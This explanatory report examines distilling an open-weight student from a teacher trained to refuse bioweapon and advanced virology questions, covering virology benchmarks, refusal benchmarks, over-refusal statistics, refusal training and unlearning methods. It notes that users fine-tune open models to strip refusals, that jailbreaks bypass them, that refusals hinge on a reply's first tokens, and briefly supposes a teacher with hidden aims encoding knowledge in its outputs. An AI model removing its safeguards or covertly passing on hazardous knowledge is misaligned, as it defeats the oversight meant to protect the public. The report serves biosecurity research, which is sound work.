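# Distilling an open-weight model from a teacher that refuses bioweapon and advanced virology questions

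## The proposal and the problem it answers

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and train further. Publishing one makes available everything the model has learned, which for the most capable language models now includes a good deal of practical virology. One proposal for leaving the virology out is to fine-tune a large model, the teacher, to refuse questions about bioweapons and advanced virology, then train a smaller model, the student, to imitate the teacher's outputs. The developer publishes only the student. Because the teacher never answers the hazardous questions, the student never sees an answer to imitate, and the developer hopes it will remain ignorant of these subjects while becoming competent at nearly everything else.

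Knowledge distillation is training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. Developers have used it for years to make models smaller and cheaper to run. Using it to control what knowledge a model contains is a newer idea that few people have tried.

### Open weights and the limits of refusal

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model over the internet. It can monitor what people ask, filter the model's inputs and outputs, ban accounts, and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A developer who publishes weights gives up these controls, because the copies are on other people's machines and it cannot recall them. A filter released with the weights is a separate program that users can choose not to run.

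This matters more because open-weight models are close behind the leading closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its November update, put the gap at less than a year and shrinking, and judged that the techniques for making open-weight models safer were still immature.

Once a model's weights are public, the only remaining safeguards are those in the weights themselves, mainly refusal. Refusal fine-tuning is further training that makes a model decline a class of requests, but it can leave the model's knowledge unchanged. Lee and colleagues start from this problem in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They write that ordinary safety training discourages a model from using an ability on common inputs but leaves the ability intact. They add that unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge or skills from an existing model, mostly has the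 same weakness, because a few steps of further training bring the ability back.

Anyone who has the weights can carry out those few steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models that users had fine-tuned to switch off safeguards or perform harmful tasks. Fine-tuning for innocent purposes can also weaken refusals.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model may be able to remove its refusals. The alternative is a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, a study by EleutherAI, a group that builds and studies open models, argues that a model with no idea how to do something dangerous is unlikely to help with it, even if it never refuses. EleutherAI used data filtering, which means removing documents on a hazardous subject before a model is first trained. The distillation proposal aims at the same ignorance but starts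 from a teacher that already has the knowledge.

### Why virology

Language models could help people develop several kinds of weapon. Virology gets most of the attention because viruses spread, so a single group that succeeded once could harm people everywhere.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) breaks the risk into three factors: how many people have the skills to make a biological weapon, how many of them would want to, and how much harm the weapon could do. The top virology programmes have trained a few hundred people, none of whom has chosen to start a pandemic. The essay argues that if chatbots make comparable skills available to hundreds of millions of people, the chance of a deliberate release grows by orders of magnitude, even if the share of people with bad intentions stays tiny.

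A chatbot adds to the danger only to the extent that a lack of knowledge is what has been holding people back. Working with viruses also takes a laboratory, materials and practical experience, none of which a chatbot supplies. Whether knowledge is the barrier is the main point of dispute about how much AI adds to the danger, and there is no clear answer yet. Developers have nonetheless begun to treat the danger as a real possibility. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons of this class.

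The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt discussed that announcement in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025). He expects open models at this level to take a heavy toll, though he thinks their benefits may outweigh it. He declines to campaign against open releases, but if a company publishes a model that can substantially assist amateurs, he wants the company to at least filter virology out of the training data and to push publicly for better screening of DNA orders.

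### Measuring virology: the Virology Capabilities Test

Showing that a model lacks virology knowledge requires a test, and the one that comes up most often is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built it with the Center for AI Safety, and they published the first results in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers, 57 expert virologists helped write it, many of them drawing on niche problems from their own experiments.

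The original test has 322 questions, many with images, covering virus isolation, genetic manipulation, tissue culture and the troubleshooting of experiments. The questions target dual-use methods, which both a vaccine researcher and an attacker could want, and leave out overtly hazardous material and general molecular biology. The answers are meant to be hard to find with a search engine, so that a good score reflects the kind of knowledge people usually pick up in the lab.

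The scoring is strict. In the recommended format each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model must pick out all the true ones and none of the false ones. If *S* is the correct set of statements for a question and *Ŝ* the set that the model selects, then

accuracy = (number of questions on which *Ŝ* = *S*) ÷ (number of questions).

There is no partial credit. Four statements allow 15 non-empty selections and ten allow 1,023, so blind guessing scores between about 7% and 0.1%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, which is well above chance and reflects real skill, even though it looks low. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that they had internet access and answered questions from their own sub-areas of expertise.

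Models had passed it by the 2025 results, in which OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. On questions matched to each expert's speciality, GPT-4o did better than 53% of the virologists, Gemini 1.5 Pro better than 67%, and o3 better than roughly 95%. A year later SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before.

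Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more informative results for open releases. It compares the company's own open-weight model, Beam, with twelve others on the 107 text-only questions of a July 2026 revision of the test, which has 279 questions.

| Model | Weights | Questions | Model's score | Experts' score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | closed | 322, text and images | 43.8% | 22.1% | Center for AI Safety |
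| GPT-5.5, pre-release | closed | 322, text and images | 52.0% | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 107, text only | 56.4% | 21.1% | Reflection AI |
| Inkling 1T | open | 107, text only | 55.5% | 21.1% | Reflection AI |
| Beam | open | 107, text only | 52% | 21.1% | Reflection AI |
| Kimi K3 | open | 107, text only | 50.5% | 21.1% | Reflection AI |

The table shows that models anyone can download now score more than twice as high as experts on this kind of question. The two sets of questions differ, so the scores don't establish that GLM-5.2 is better at virology than GPT-5.5.

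It is much less clear how much that helps a would-be attacker. The VCT scores answers to questions. It doesn't test whether a model would agree to help with something harmful, whether a person could follow its advice, or whether the work would succeed in a laboratory. In a small trial run by Reflection AI, twenty people without a science education had five hours to write a plan for one hazardous virology project, ten of them with an early version of Beam and ten with Kimi K3. An expert grader gave seventeen of the twenty a score of zero. One participant, using Kimi K3, did far better than everyone else. The trial was too small to settle anything, and nobody tested the plans in practice, but the result is a reason not to treat a VCT score as a measure of what a novice can do. Greenblatt called the VCT the "current best public test" in 2025, and it seems right to read that as the best of a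 limited set.

The Center for AI Safety reports that, based on the test, its creators recommend that AI developers keep highly dual-use virology out of publicly available systems and give it only to verified researchers at institutions with proper safety procedures. A company with a closed model can do this through user accounts. An open-weight model has no accounts, so the only way to follow the recommendation is to publish a model that lacks this knowledge.

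### Measuring theory: WMDP-Bio

Experiments on removing knowledge mostly use a different measure, WMDP-Bio, which is the biology part of a public multiple-choice benchmark called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. Researchers who remove hazardous knowledge therefore hope to see the score fall towards 25%. EleutherAI, for example, used WMDP-Bio to test whether its filtering had worked.

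WMDP is called a proxy because its questions cover theoretical concepts that somebody working towards a weapon would need, rather than the most dangerous knowledge itself, which a public benchmark can't publish. AI Frontiers reports that o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored about 87% on WMDP, against 60% for human experts. It concedes that this result leaves open how useful the model would be in the lab, which the VCT is meant to measure.

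WMDP-Bio is a proxy, and it can mislead in either direction. A model might lose the textbook facts that the benchmark covers but keep some practical skill that it doesn't test. A model might also score well on theory taught in any university course and be of little use to an attacker. A low score is still informative, because a model that fails on the basics would be unlikely to excel at the advanced material, but it doesn't establish on its own that the model is safe to publish.

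### How the proposal works

1. **Fine-tune the teacher to refuse.** The developer starts with a large, capable model and decides which topics it should decline. It then trains the model until it reliably refuses questions on those topics and answers other questions as well as before. The teacher still has the hazardous knowledge at this point, and its weights stay private.

2. **Generate the training material.** The developer runs the teacher on an enormous and varied set of inputs covering everything the student should be able to do: mathematics, programming, languages, ordinary biology and so on. It records either the text that the teacher writes or the teacher's soft labels, meaning its full probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word) rather than just the token it picks. Where an input strays into the forbidden area, the record holds a refusal. The developer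 can keep such records, so that the student learns to refuse as well, or throw them out.

3. **Train the student and release it.** The student begins from random initialisation, which means random parameters, so that it knows nothing before distillation. It trains on the teacher's material until it performs well enough. The developer checks what it can and can't do, and publishes the weights.

It is important that the student starts from random weights. Most fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on a large part of the internet, and such a student would have virology knowledge from that training, regardless of which questions the teacher refused.

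Developers already do something that resembles the proposal from the outside. On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. Meta distilled it from its larger Muse, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The proposal is meant for teachers like the models in that larger family. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers a closed member of the family, states that tests without safeguards could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology, and that Meta relied on safeguards to reduce the risk.

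Reflection AI compared thirteen models, including Muse Glimmer. Muse Glimmer had the best result on a SecureBio test of refusals, declining 77.1% of the high-risk biological requests. But all thirteen models scored at least 48.3% on a companion test to the VCT about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Muse Glimmer is thus a distilled, open-weight model that knows the subject even though it refused most of the high-risk requests. Distillation doesn't leave a subject out unless the developer sets it up to do so.

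### Where the idea comes from

Greenblatt published the reasoning in June 2025 in Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*. Most of the post is about whether distillation could remove bad intentions from a powerful model, but in one section Greenblatt proposes using it for "precise capability and knowledge control".

Greenblatt argues that a developer has more choice over its training data once it has a strong model. When training the first one, the developer may have to keep some data that teaches unwanted abilities, because the same data may also make the model generally capable. The finished model can then generate text on any subject, so the developer can build a new training set that demonstrates the general ability and avoids the unwanted parts. Greenblatt thinks this is most appealing when the student is trained from scratch, or from a weaker model with little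 knowledge of the world. He sets aside methods that copy the teacher's internal structure into the student, since these would lose much of the safety benefit. His extreme example is a model with very little explicit knowledge of AI, rather than of biology.

Greenblatt is fairly cautious about the method. A capable student could work out missing facts from general ability, so the method might remove practice more than knowledge. It is also unclear how much a student can infer about things the teacher represented internally but never wrote down. Developers will struggle to predict which knowledge a useful model needs, and will be tempted to put more of it back. A teacher with hidden aims might also deliberately encode knowledge in its outputs. Greenblatt is confident that distillation can use little computing power to reproduce what a model learned through reinforcement learning (training by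 trial and reward), but he is much less sure about the broad knowledge from its first training on text. For instance, he doesn't know whether one could match GPT-4.5 as it was before fine-tuning with a fifth of the original computing power.

Lee and colleagues independently published the closest experimental work in the same month. They used unlearning methods to suppress an ability in a teacher, then distilled that teacher into a randomly initialised student. The Redwood Research post cites their paper as an example of the idea in use.

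The idea of replacing unlearning with refusal came up in the online discussion of that paper. Lee and colleagues had their teacher assign probabilities to existing text. Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, suggested that a developer could get more robustness, though less efficiently, by training on text written by a model that refuses to talk about harmful topics. His reason was that a refusal often depends on only the first few tokens of a response. A teacher that is predicting the next word of an existing virology article has no chance to refuse, so its predictions will reflect what it knows. Having the teacher write the text avoids this, because it would refuse to write the article.

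Roger's remark, a sentence or two in a technical exchange, does not describe a biology release or a student smaller than its teacher. Greenblatt's post does not cover using refusals to withhold knowledge, and its default student is about as large as the teacher. The full proposal combines these ideas and applies them to virology.

### The argument in five premises

The case for releasing such a student rests on five claims, and a failure in any one of them would undo it.

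1. **The developer can make the teacher refuse the right things.** Somebody has to draw a line through biology, with hazardous virology on one side and medicine, public health and ordinary teaching on the other, and the teacher has to respect that line across millions of outputs.

2. **The student learns only what the teacher shows.** The teacher still has the knowledge. The premise is that none of it reaches the student through the teacher's other answers, through its soft labels, or through the student's own ability to join harmless facts together.

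3. **General ability comes through.** If the student is noticeably worse than other open models at programming, reasoning or everyday science, people will use those instead, and the safer model will sit unused.

4. **The missing knowledge is costly to put back.** Anyone can train the published student further on virology texts. Researchers check for this with a relearning test: they train the model on the removed material and measure how fast the ability returns. Ideally it would return no faster than in a model that had never met the subject. The premise also has to cover a user who leaves the weights alone and simply hands the student the relevant documents to read.

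5. **The release leaves less risk than the alternatives.** These include publishing nothing, publishing a model built with data filtering, and publishing an ordinary model that refuses. The comparison also has to take in the open-weight models already in circulation, several of which outscore expert virologists.

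## Preparing the teacher: what it should refuse and how it is trained

Someone has to decide which questions are hazardous before a teacher can be trained to refuse them. The teacher should clearly refuse to help make or release a biological weapon, and it should clearly answer a question about how the kidneys work. The harder cases involve a large body of virology that vaccine researchers use every day and that an attacker could also use. These cases cause most of the trouble with the first premise.

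### Where advanced virology begins

The most detailed public attempt to draw a boundary between what a model should answer and what it should refuse is BioTIER, a benchmark from SecureBio (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand and kept only those that passed three rounds of review. The benchmark has three sets of prompts, each with its own rule about who should get an answer.

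| Set | Prompts | Some of its themes | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | weaponisation, large-scale production, bypassing biodefence, immune escape, assessment of pandemic potential | nobody, apart from vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | viral reverse genetics, general pathogen engineering, toxin engineering, biosafety documentation | verified researchers |
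| Related Biology | 144 | immunology, biochemistry, epidemiology, vaccines and treatments, the history and politics of biological weapons | everyone |

The sets rank topics by how much harm they could do, not by the asker's intent. Catastrophe Avoidance contains requests that are plainly about weapons, but it also contains immune escape and the assessment of pandemic potential, which public health laboratories study to prepare for outbreaks.

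For the distillation proposal, "advanced virology" is best understood as the technical virology in Catastrophe Avoidance and the dual-use set, meaning detailed, practical knowledge of how to obtain, grow, alter and assess dangerous viruses. The teacher could still answer conceptual questions about virus structure, life cycles, evolution, symptoms, vaccines and diagnostics. The VCT tests roughly the knowledge that this definition would withhold. SecureBio uses BioTIER in much the same way when it publishes, withholding material that falls within the prompts a model should refuse.

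The line depends on the level of detail, so the same subject can fall on either side of it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, which could be harmless or harmful depending on who asks. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but so would somebody who wanted a virus to evade immunity. BioTIER splits this subject, giving everyone access to antigenic drift, the gradual change of those proteins, but blocking immune escape for all users.

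BioTIER lets everyone ask how laboratory biosafety levels work. It puts templates for biosafety paperwork, which new university laboratories need, in the dual-use set because they could also help someone obtain controlled materials.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) includes a pair of tasks about toxins. One asks for help designing molecules that bind to a snake toxin, which resembles ordinary work on antivenoms. The other, hazardous task asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and only an attached data file shows that the protein is toxic.

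Wybitul proposes checking credentials, so that people with a biosafety certificate get answers that others don't. He also suggests breaking broad topics into components, such as acquisition, cultivation and purification, and rating each by how often people use it for harmless and harmful purposes. He accepts that some harmful projects may consist entirely of components that harmless work also needs. The developer of an open-weight model can rate components this way but can't check users' credentials.

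The student therefore has to either answer the dual-use set for everybody or refuse it for everybody. BioTIER's rule for the general public is to refuse, and a student that follows it will be no use to a legitimate virologist working on reverse genetics. But Wybitul estimates from the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset on how people use Anthropic's models, that only about 0.85% of queries concern pathogens at all. That figure doesn't measure how valuable the queries are, and some of them presumably come from doctors who treat infections. Still, it suggests that a general-purpose model could refuse a fairly wide range of questions around virology without most users noticing.

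### How well existing models keep to the line

A model under-refuses when it answers one of the 398 prompts it should refuse for the general public, and over-refuses when it refuses one of the 144 it should answer. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers for both errors, running each prompt ten times with no tools and no attempt to trick the model into answering. If a provider's filter had not blocked the request, three smaller models voted on whether the reply was a refusal. Substantive replies counted as answers even if they included warnings, and vague replies that avoided the substance counted as refusals.

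Applied Scientific Intelligence, which runs a similar benchmark called RefusalBench, combines the two errors into one number known as Youden's J:

J = (share of hazardous prompts refused) − (share of benign prompts refused).

A model that separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly scores 1, and one that refuses all prompts or none scores 0. The last column of the table below applies the formula to some of the BioTIER results. The table gives a range where Marshall and colleagues report one for a group of models.

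| Model | Weights | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 96.4% | 76.3% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 95.5% | 78.7% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 94.9% | 86.3–89.4% | 0.81–0.84 |
| Grok 4.20 (May) | closed | 80.2% | 95.3–97.8% | 0.76–0.78 |
| GPT-oss 120B | open | 47.1% | 98–100% | 0.45–0.47 |
| GPT-oss 20B | open | 37.1% | 98–100% | 0.35–0.37 |
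| GLM 5.2 | open | 33.4% | 98–100% | 0.31–0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | open | 5.6% | 98–100% | 0.04–0.06 |

The models that refuse the largest share of hazardous prompts also refuse the largest share of harmless ones, but the tradeoff varies between models. Claude Opus 4.8's refusal rate on hazardous prompts is 1.5 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, while its answer rate on harmless prompts is at least ten points higher.

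The averages also don't show where over-refusal happens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined 23.7% of the benign prompts, or about 34 of the 144. Marshall and colleagues found that such errors clustered among the 60 benign prompts written to be close to the boundary. If all 34 refusals were among these, the model refused more than half of them. Over-refusal is rare across the 52 models, most of which answered more than 98% of the benign prompts.

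Open-weight models did badly at refusing. OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B had the highest refusal rate among them, at 47.1%, and models from the Kimi, DeepSeek and Llama families fell below 30%. They rarely refuse harmless questions, but mainly because they seldom refuse at all. Muse Glimmer's refusal rate suggests that open-weight models can do better, but a developer using an existing one as the teacher shouldn't rely on its built-in refusals.

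In the Catastrophe Avoidance set, nearly every model did poorly on one theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme, and it accounts for 42–45% of the hazardous prompts that the four most cautious models got wrong. A teacher could therefore have an excellent average score and still write freely about one of the most important subjects to refuse.

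When Marshall and colleagues retested four of the closed models in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to benign prompts barely changed. The refusals now came almost entirely from a filter that Google runs outside the model. This is encouraging for the proposal because the teacher stays on the developer's machines, where the developer can add as many filters as it likes.

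### Refusing words instead of hazards

A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model recognises hazards. Wintermute and colleagues tested sixteen configurations, each a model combined with the software that lets it work as an agent. They used 61 routine research tasks adapted from published papers and 46 invented tasks that conceal a hazard, often in an attached file. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

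Across the sixteen configurations, refusal rates on routine and hazardous tasks had a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the wording of the request triggers both kinds of refusal. The routine tasks were full of terms like "pathogen", which the writers of the hazardous tasks had avoided. Most refusals came from the providers' filters before the model had done any work. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%.

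The comparison is deliberately harsh, because the hazardous tasks were built to get past a superficial check. Wintermute and colleagues also don't claim that every routine task is completely safe. A developer preparing a teacher writes or selects the prompts and has no reason to hide anything in them. Even so, a teacher that reacts to vocabulary would refuse to discuss antivenoms but answer a hazardous question phrased in plain words, and the student would learn both mistakes.

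*RefusalBench* (Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic) avoids the problem of vocabulary by design. Its 141 prompts come in 47 bundles of three, and each bundle keeps the task the same while the risk rises from benign to borderline to dual-use. A model has to distinguish these risk levels to do well. In the public table, two open-weight models fail in opposite ways. Llama 3.3 70B refused almost nothing and has a J of 0.01, while Kimi K2.6 refused about 91% of the benign prompts and nearly all the others, and has a J of 0.09.

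That last result is hard to reconcile with BioTIER, where the same Kimi model answered most of the hazardous prompts and nearly all the benign ones. The two teams may have used different services to access the model, or the wording of RefusalBench's tasks may affect how often it refuses. A refusal rate depends on the prompts and the set-up, so a developer has to measure its teacher's rate on the kind of prompts that will produce the training material.

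### Training the refusal

The procedure is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the care goes mostly into the examples.

1. Write the policy. For each theme, the developer states what the teacher should refuse, what it should answer, and how much detail is too much. The policy should depend on the content of the request and ignore who seems to be asking. Chatbots often learn to judge whether a request sounds legitimate, and Wybitul points out that they can only judge from what the user writes. For a teacher this habit is harmful. A detailed answer to somebody who sounds like a vaccine researcher goes into the same training material as everything else.

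2. Collect prompts to refuse and similar prompts to answer. Each prompt to refuse gets a short refusal as its target. Each prompt to answer gets a good answer, which can come from the model as it was before fine-tuning. Matched sets like those in RefusalBench are valuable here, because they leave the model no way to succeed by spotting words. The BioTIER team varied its prompts in directness, length, tone and expertise for the same reason.

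3. Fine-tune the model on both kinds of example with the cross-entropy loss given below.

4. Measure under-refusal and over-refusal on held-out prompts, meaning prompts that played no part in the training. It helps to hold out some whole themes too, to see whether the refusals carry over to subjects that the examples didn't cover. Results need to be broken down by theme, or a blind spot will disappear into the average.

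5. Write new examples where the teacher went wrong, train again, and test on fresh prompts. Reusing the same test over many rounds would slowly turn it into training material.

Suppose a training example consists of a prompt x and a target reply with tokens y₁, y₂, and so on up to y_T. The cross-entropy loss for that example is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and the sum runs over the tokens of the reply. The probability p is the one that the model gives to the correct next token after seeing the prompt and the earlier part of the reply. If the model is certain of every token, the loss is zero, and it grows as the model gives the right tokens less probability. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss over all the examples. The formula is the same for refusals and for answers, so the balance between them depends on how many examples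 of each kind the developer includes and how much weight it gives them.

Preparing the teacher is easier in one respect than making a public chatbot safe, because the teacher sees only prompts that the developer chose. It therefore doesn't matter much whether a determined user could jailbreak it. Marshall and colleagues list the absence of jailbreak attempts as a limitation of BioTIER, but the refusal rate without them is the right measure for this purpose.

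### The ETH Zurich model

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2025) fine-tuned a large model to refuse biology questions, though for a different purpose. They wanted to measure how good a model's answers are after a jailbreak has bypassed its refusals. This is difficult to do with truly hazardous questions, because checking the answers takes expertise and there is no version of the model without refusal training to compare with. They therefore trained models to refuse subjects whose answers are easy to mark, including multiple-choice biology.

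Nikolić and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained it for one pass over 9,998 samples. The samples paired biology prompts with refusals, which were worded in varied ways so that the model wouldn't become too rigid. They note that this variety can result in a lower overall refusal rate than a strict, uniform instruction would.

SPY Lab's *Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct_refuse_biology*, the card that the ETH group published with the model, puts refusal at 85% of WMDP-Bio questions. The model consists of LoRA weights. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned version uses

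W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are two much thinner matrices, and only B and A change during training. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, W has about 67 million entries. If the thin matrices have a width of 16, B and A together have about 262,000. Without the addition, the original model is back exactly as it was, so all the biology must still be there. For a teacher that stays private, this does no harm.

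The 85% applies to multiple-choice questions in one format, which asks for the letter of the correct answer followed by an explanation. A teacher producing training material would mostly write free text. The ETH model's task was also easier than the proposal's, because it was meant to refuse all of biology. However, the model came from a single short round of training by people who needed a test subject, and the best closed models refuse about 96% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts while making much finer distinctions between what to refuse and what to answer. It seems fair to treat 85% as what a first attempt achieves.

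Nikolić and colleagues trained other versions to refuse maths. Fine-tuning made the 70B model refuse 95.5% of maths problems, while an instruction alone made it refuse 99.6%. The same kind of instruction made an 8B model refuse only 69.5%. The developer could use both methods together, because it controls everything the teacher reads.

Training the model to refuse biology questions seems to have done little harm to its other abilities. SPY Lab's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuse bio* gives figures for a smaller version, which also refuses 85% of WMDP-Bio questions. Its accuracy in maths was 88.5% before the training and 87.0% after, a difference Nikolić and colleagues regard as insignificant. However, they used the easiest level of a maths benchmark, and maths is far removed from virology. Damage would be more likely in medicine and the rest of biology, but it can't be measured there with this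 model, which was meant to refuse those questions.

### How many answers slip through

A refusal rate that sounds high can leave a lot of hazardous text behind. As an illustration, suppose that 10,000 hazardous prompts find their way into the teacher's inputs. A teacher that refuses 85% of them answers the other 1,500. The developer then runs a filter over the outputs, and the filter catches 95% of those answers. That leaves 75 in the training material. In general,

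answers left = N × (1 − r) × (1 − c),

where N is the number of hazardous prompts, r the share that the teacher refuses and c the share of the remaining answers that the filter catches. The table repeats the calculation with the best open-weight and closed refusal rates from BioTIER.

| Teacher's refusal rate | Answers out of 10,000 | Left after a 95% filter |
|---|---|---|
| 47.1% (best open-weight model) | 5,290 | about 265 |
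| 85% (the ETH model's rate) | 1,500 | 75 |
| 96.4% (best closed model) | 360 | 18 |

The formula treats c as a fixed number, which is probably too optimistic. The prompts that get past the teacher don't look hazardous to a language model, and the filter is likely to be a language model too, so it may miss the same material. Most of the models tested in BioTIER, for example, would have let through everything in its unnamed theme. If the filter caught only half of the answers that the 85% teacher lets through, 750 would remain, and many of them might concern the same subject. A filter built on different principles, such as a list of topics and terms compiled by biologists, would be less likely to miss what the teacher misses.

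A developer who wants varied training material may ask the teacher the same question several times, and each repeat is another chance for the teacher to answer a question it should refuse. If the teacher refuses a given question 90% of the time and its replies are independent, the chance of at least one answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

It is also hard to prove that a teacher is much better than this. Suppose a teacher refused all 398 of BioTIER's hazardous prompts once each. A standard rule of thumb is that if a test of n cases finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.75%, which would again allow 75 answers from 10,000 prompts. Even this limit applies only if BioTIER's prompts resemble the ones the teacher will receive. To claim a failure rate of one in 10,000, a developer needs a test of around 30,000 prompts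 with no failures.

The easiest improvement is to make N smaller. The only hazardous questions the developer needs to give the teacher are those meant to teach the student to refuse. If the developer screens out the rest first, the teacher only has to refuse the ones the screen missed.

### What over-refusal costs the student

Wrong refusals do more harm in a teacher than in a closed chatbot. If a chatbot wrongly refuses a question about vaccines, the model still has the knowledge, and the user can rephrase the question or the company can fix the refusal later. A teacher's wrong refusal keeps the answer out of the training material, and a student that started from random initialisation has no other source for it. If the developer also keeps the refusals as training examples, the student learns to decline questions of that sort, and may decline a wider range of questions than the teacher did.

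BioTIER's themes close to the boundary include symptoms and treatments, epidemiology, diagnostics and disease surveillance. An unnecessarily cautious teacher could therefore produce a student that knows biochemistry well but explains outbreaks poorly, even though many people would want to ask it questions during an outbreak.

Lee and colleagues saw a related effect when they distilled teachers that had been through unlearning. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, they suggest that the result can depend on how well the teacher has lost the unwanted ability while keeping its others.

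Developers can fill some of the gaps that refusals of harmless prompts leave in the student's medical knowledge. Once a biologist or a reliable classifier has confirmed that a refused prompt is harmless, the version of the teacher from before refusal training can answer it. This creates a second way for hazardous text to get into the training material, so a developer that cares more about keeping virology out than about the student's medical knowledge might reasonably accept the gaps.

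### Refusal compared with unlearning

Refusal fine-tuning trains the model on questions and replies, while unlearning targets the subject matter. The developer supplies a forget set, with examples of the ability to remove, and a retain set, with examples of the abilities to keep. Training then makes the model worse at predicting or representing the forget set, whether or not anyone has asked a question.

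Most experiments on distilling away an ability have used unlearning to prepare the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* compares three unlearning methods. Each trains with one loss term that degrades performance on the forget set and another that preserves performance on the retain set.

**Gradient Difference (GradDiff)** reverses ordinary training on the forget set:

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ).

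Both terms are cross-entropy losses of the kind given above. The forget term has a minus sign, so reducing the total increases the loss on the forget set, and the model learns to give the correct next token less and less probability. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so this term can keep changing the model long after the ability is gone. The retain term has to keep those changes from ruining the model.

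**Maximising Entropy (MaxEnt)** makes the model unsure instead of wrong:

L(θ) = L_uniform(θ) + L_retain(θ).

The retain term is the usual cross-entropy. L_uniform is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the model's prediction on hazardous text with a uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability (0.002% each for a vocabulary of 50,000). The term reaches zero when the two match, so unlike GradDiff it has a natural stopping point.

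**Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU)** acts on the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, instead of its predictions:

L(θ) = L_misdirect(θ) + L_preserve(θ).

Here h(x; θ) is the model's activations at a chosen layer when it reads text x, h₀(x) is the original model's activations on the same text, and v is a vector in a random direction. L_misdirect is the average squared distance between h(x; θ) and v over the forget set, and L_preserve is the average squared distance between h(x; θ) and h₀(x) over the retain set. The later layers receive something close to noise on text about the forbidden subject, and their usual input on other text.

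All three methods alter what the teacher predicts when it reads a hazardous text, and this is where they differ most from refusal.

Refusal still has practical advantages. Every major developer already trains models to refuse, and the training needs only questions, not a forget set of hazardous documents. It should also do less damage to neighbouring subjects, because the model keeps its full knowledge of biology when it answers permitted questions, whereas unlearning may degrade that knowledge. Wybitul cites work finding that abilities are hard to define and hard to remove without side effects.

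### Why a refusal mostly governs the first few tokens

A language model generates one token at a time, based on the tokens before it, so the start of a reply largely determines whether the model refuses. After an apology and "I can't", it will almost always complete the refusal, but after the first sentence of an explanation it will most likely keep explaining.

The loss function encourages this. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the teacher gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 2% and, once the refusal has begun, gives each later token a probability of 90%. The first token then adds −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss, and each later token adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. In a refusal of twenty tokens, the first accounts for roughly two thirds of the total, so training reduces the loss most by changing how the reply opens and has little to correct in the rest. The training set also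 contains no examples of an answer that breaks off halfway.

*Base LLMs refuse too* reports that models already refuse some requests after pretraining, before any fine-tuning. It also reports that the internal pattern behind refusal was already present in two small, older models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, and fine-tuning seems to have strengthened it. The results were less clear for a third model, LLaMA 1 7B, and all three are far smaller than a plausible teacher. If the finding holds for larger models, refusal training mostly changes when a model uses a response it already has.

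*BioRefusalAudit* (2026) notes that four biology benchmarks, including the VCT and WMDP-Bio, can't distinguish a shallow refusal from a deep one because they measure only what a model outputs or whether it completes a task. BioTIER and the ETH model's 85% figure have the same limitation, since both rely on counting refusals in finished replies.

This is why Roger suggests having the teacher write the training text itself. Even a shallow refusal then keeps the hazardous answer out of that text. A teacher prepared with one of the unlearning methods can also supply soft labels for existing text, because its predictions on hazardous passages have changed.

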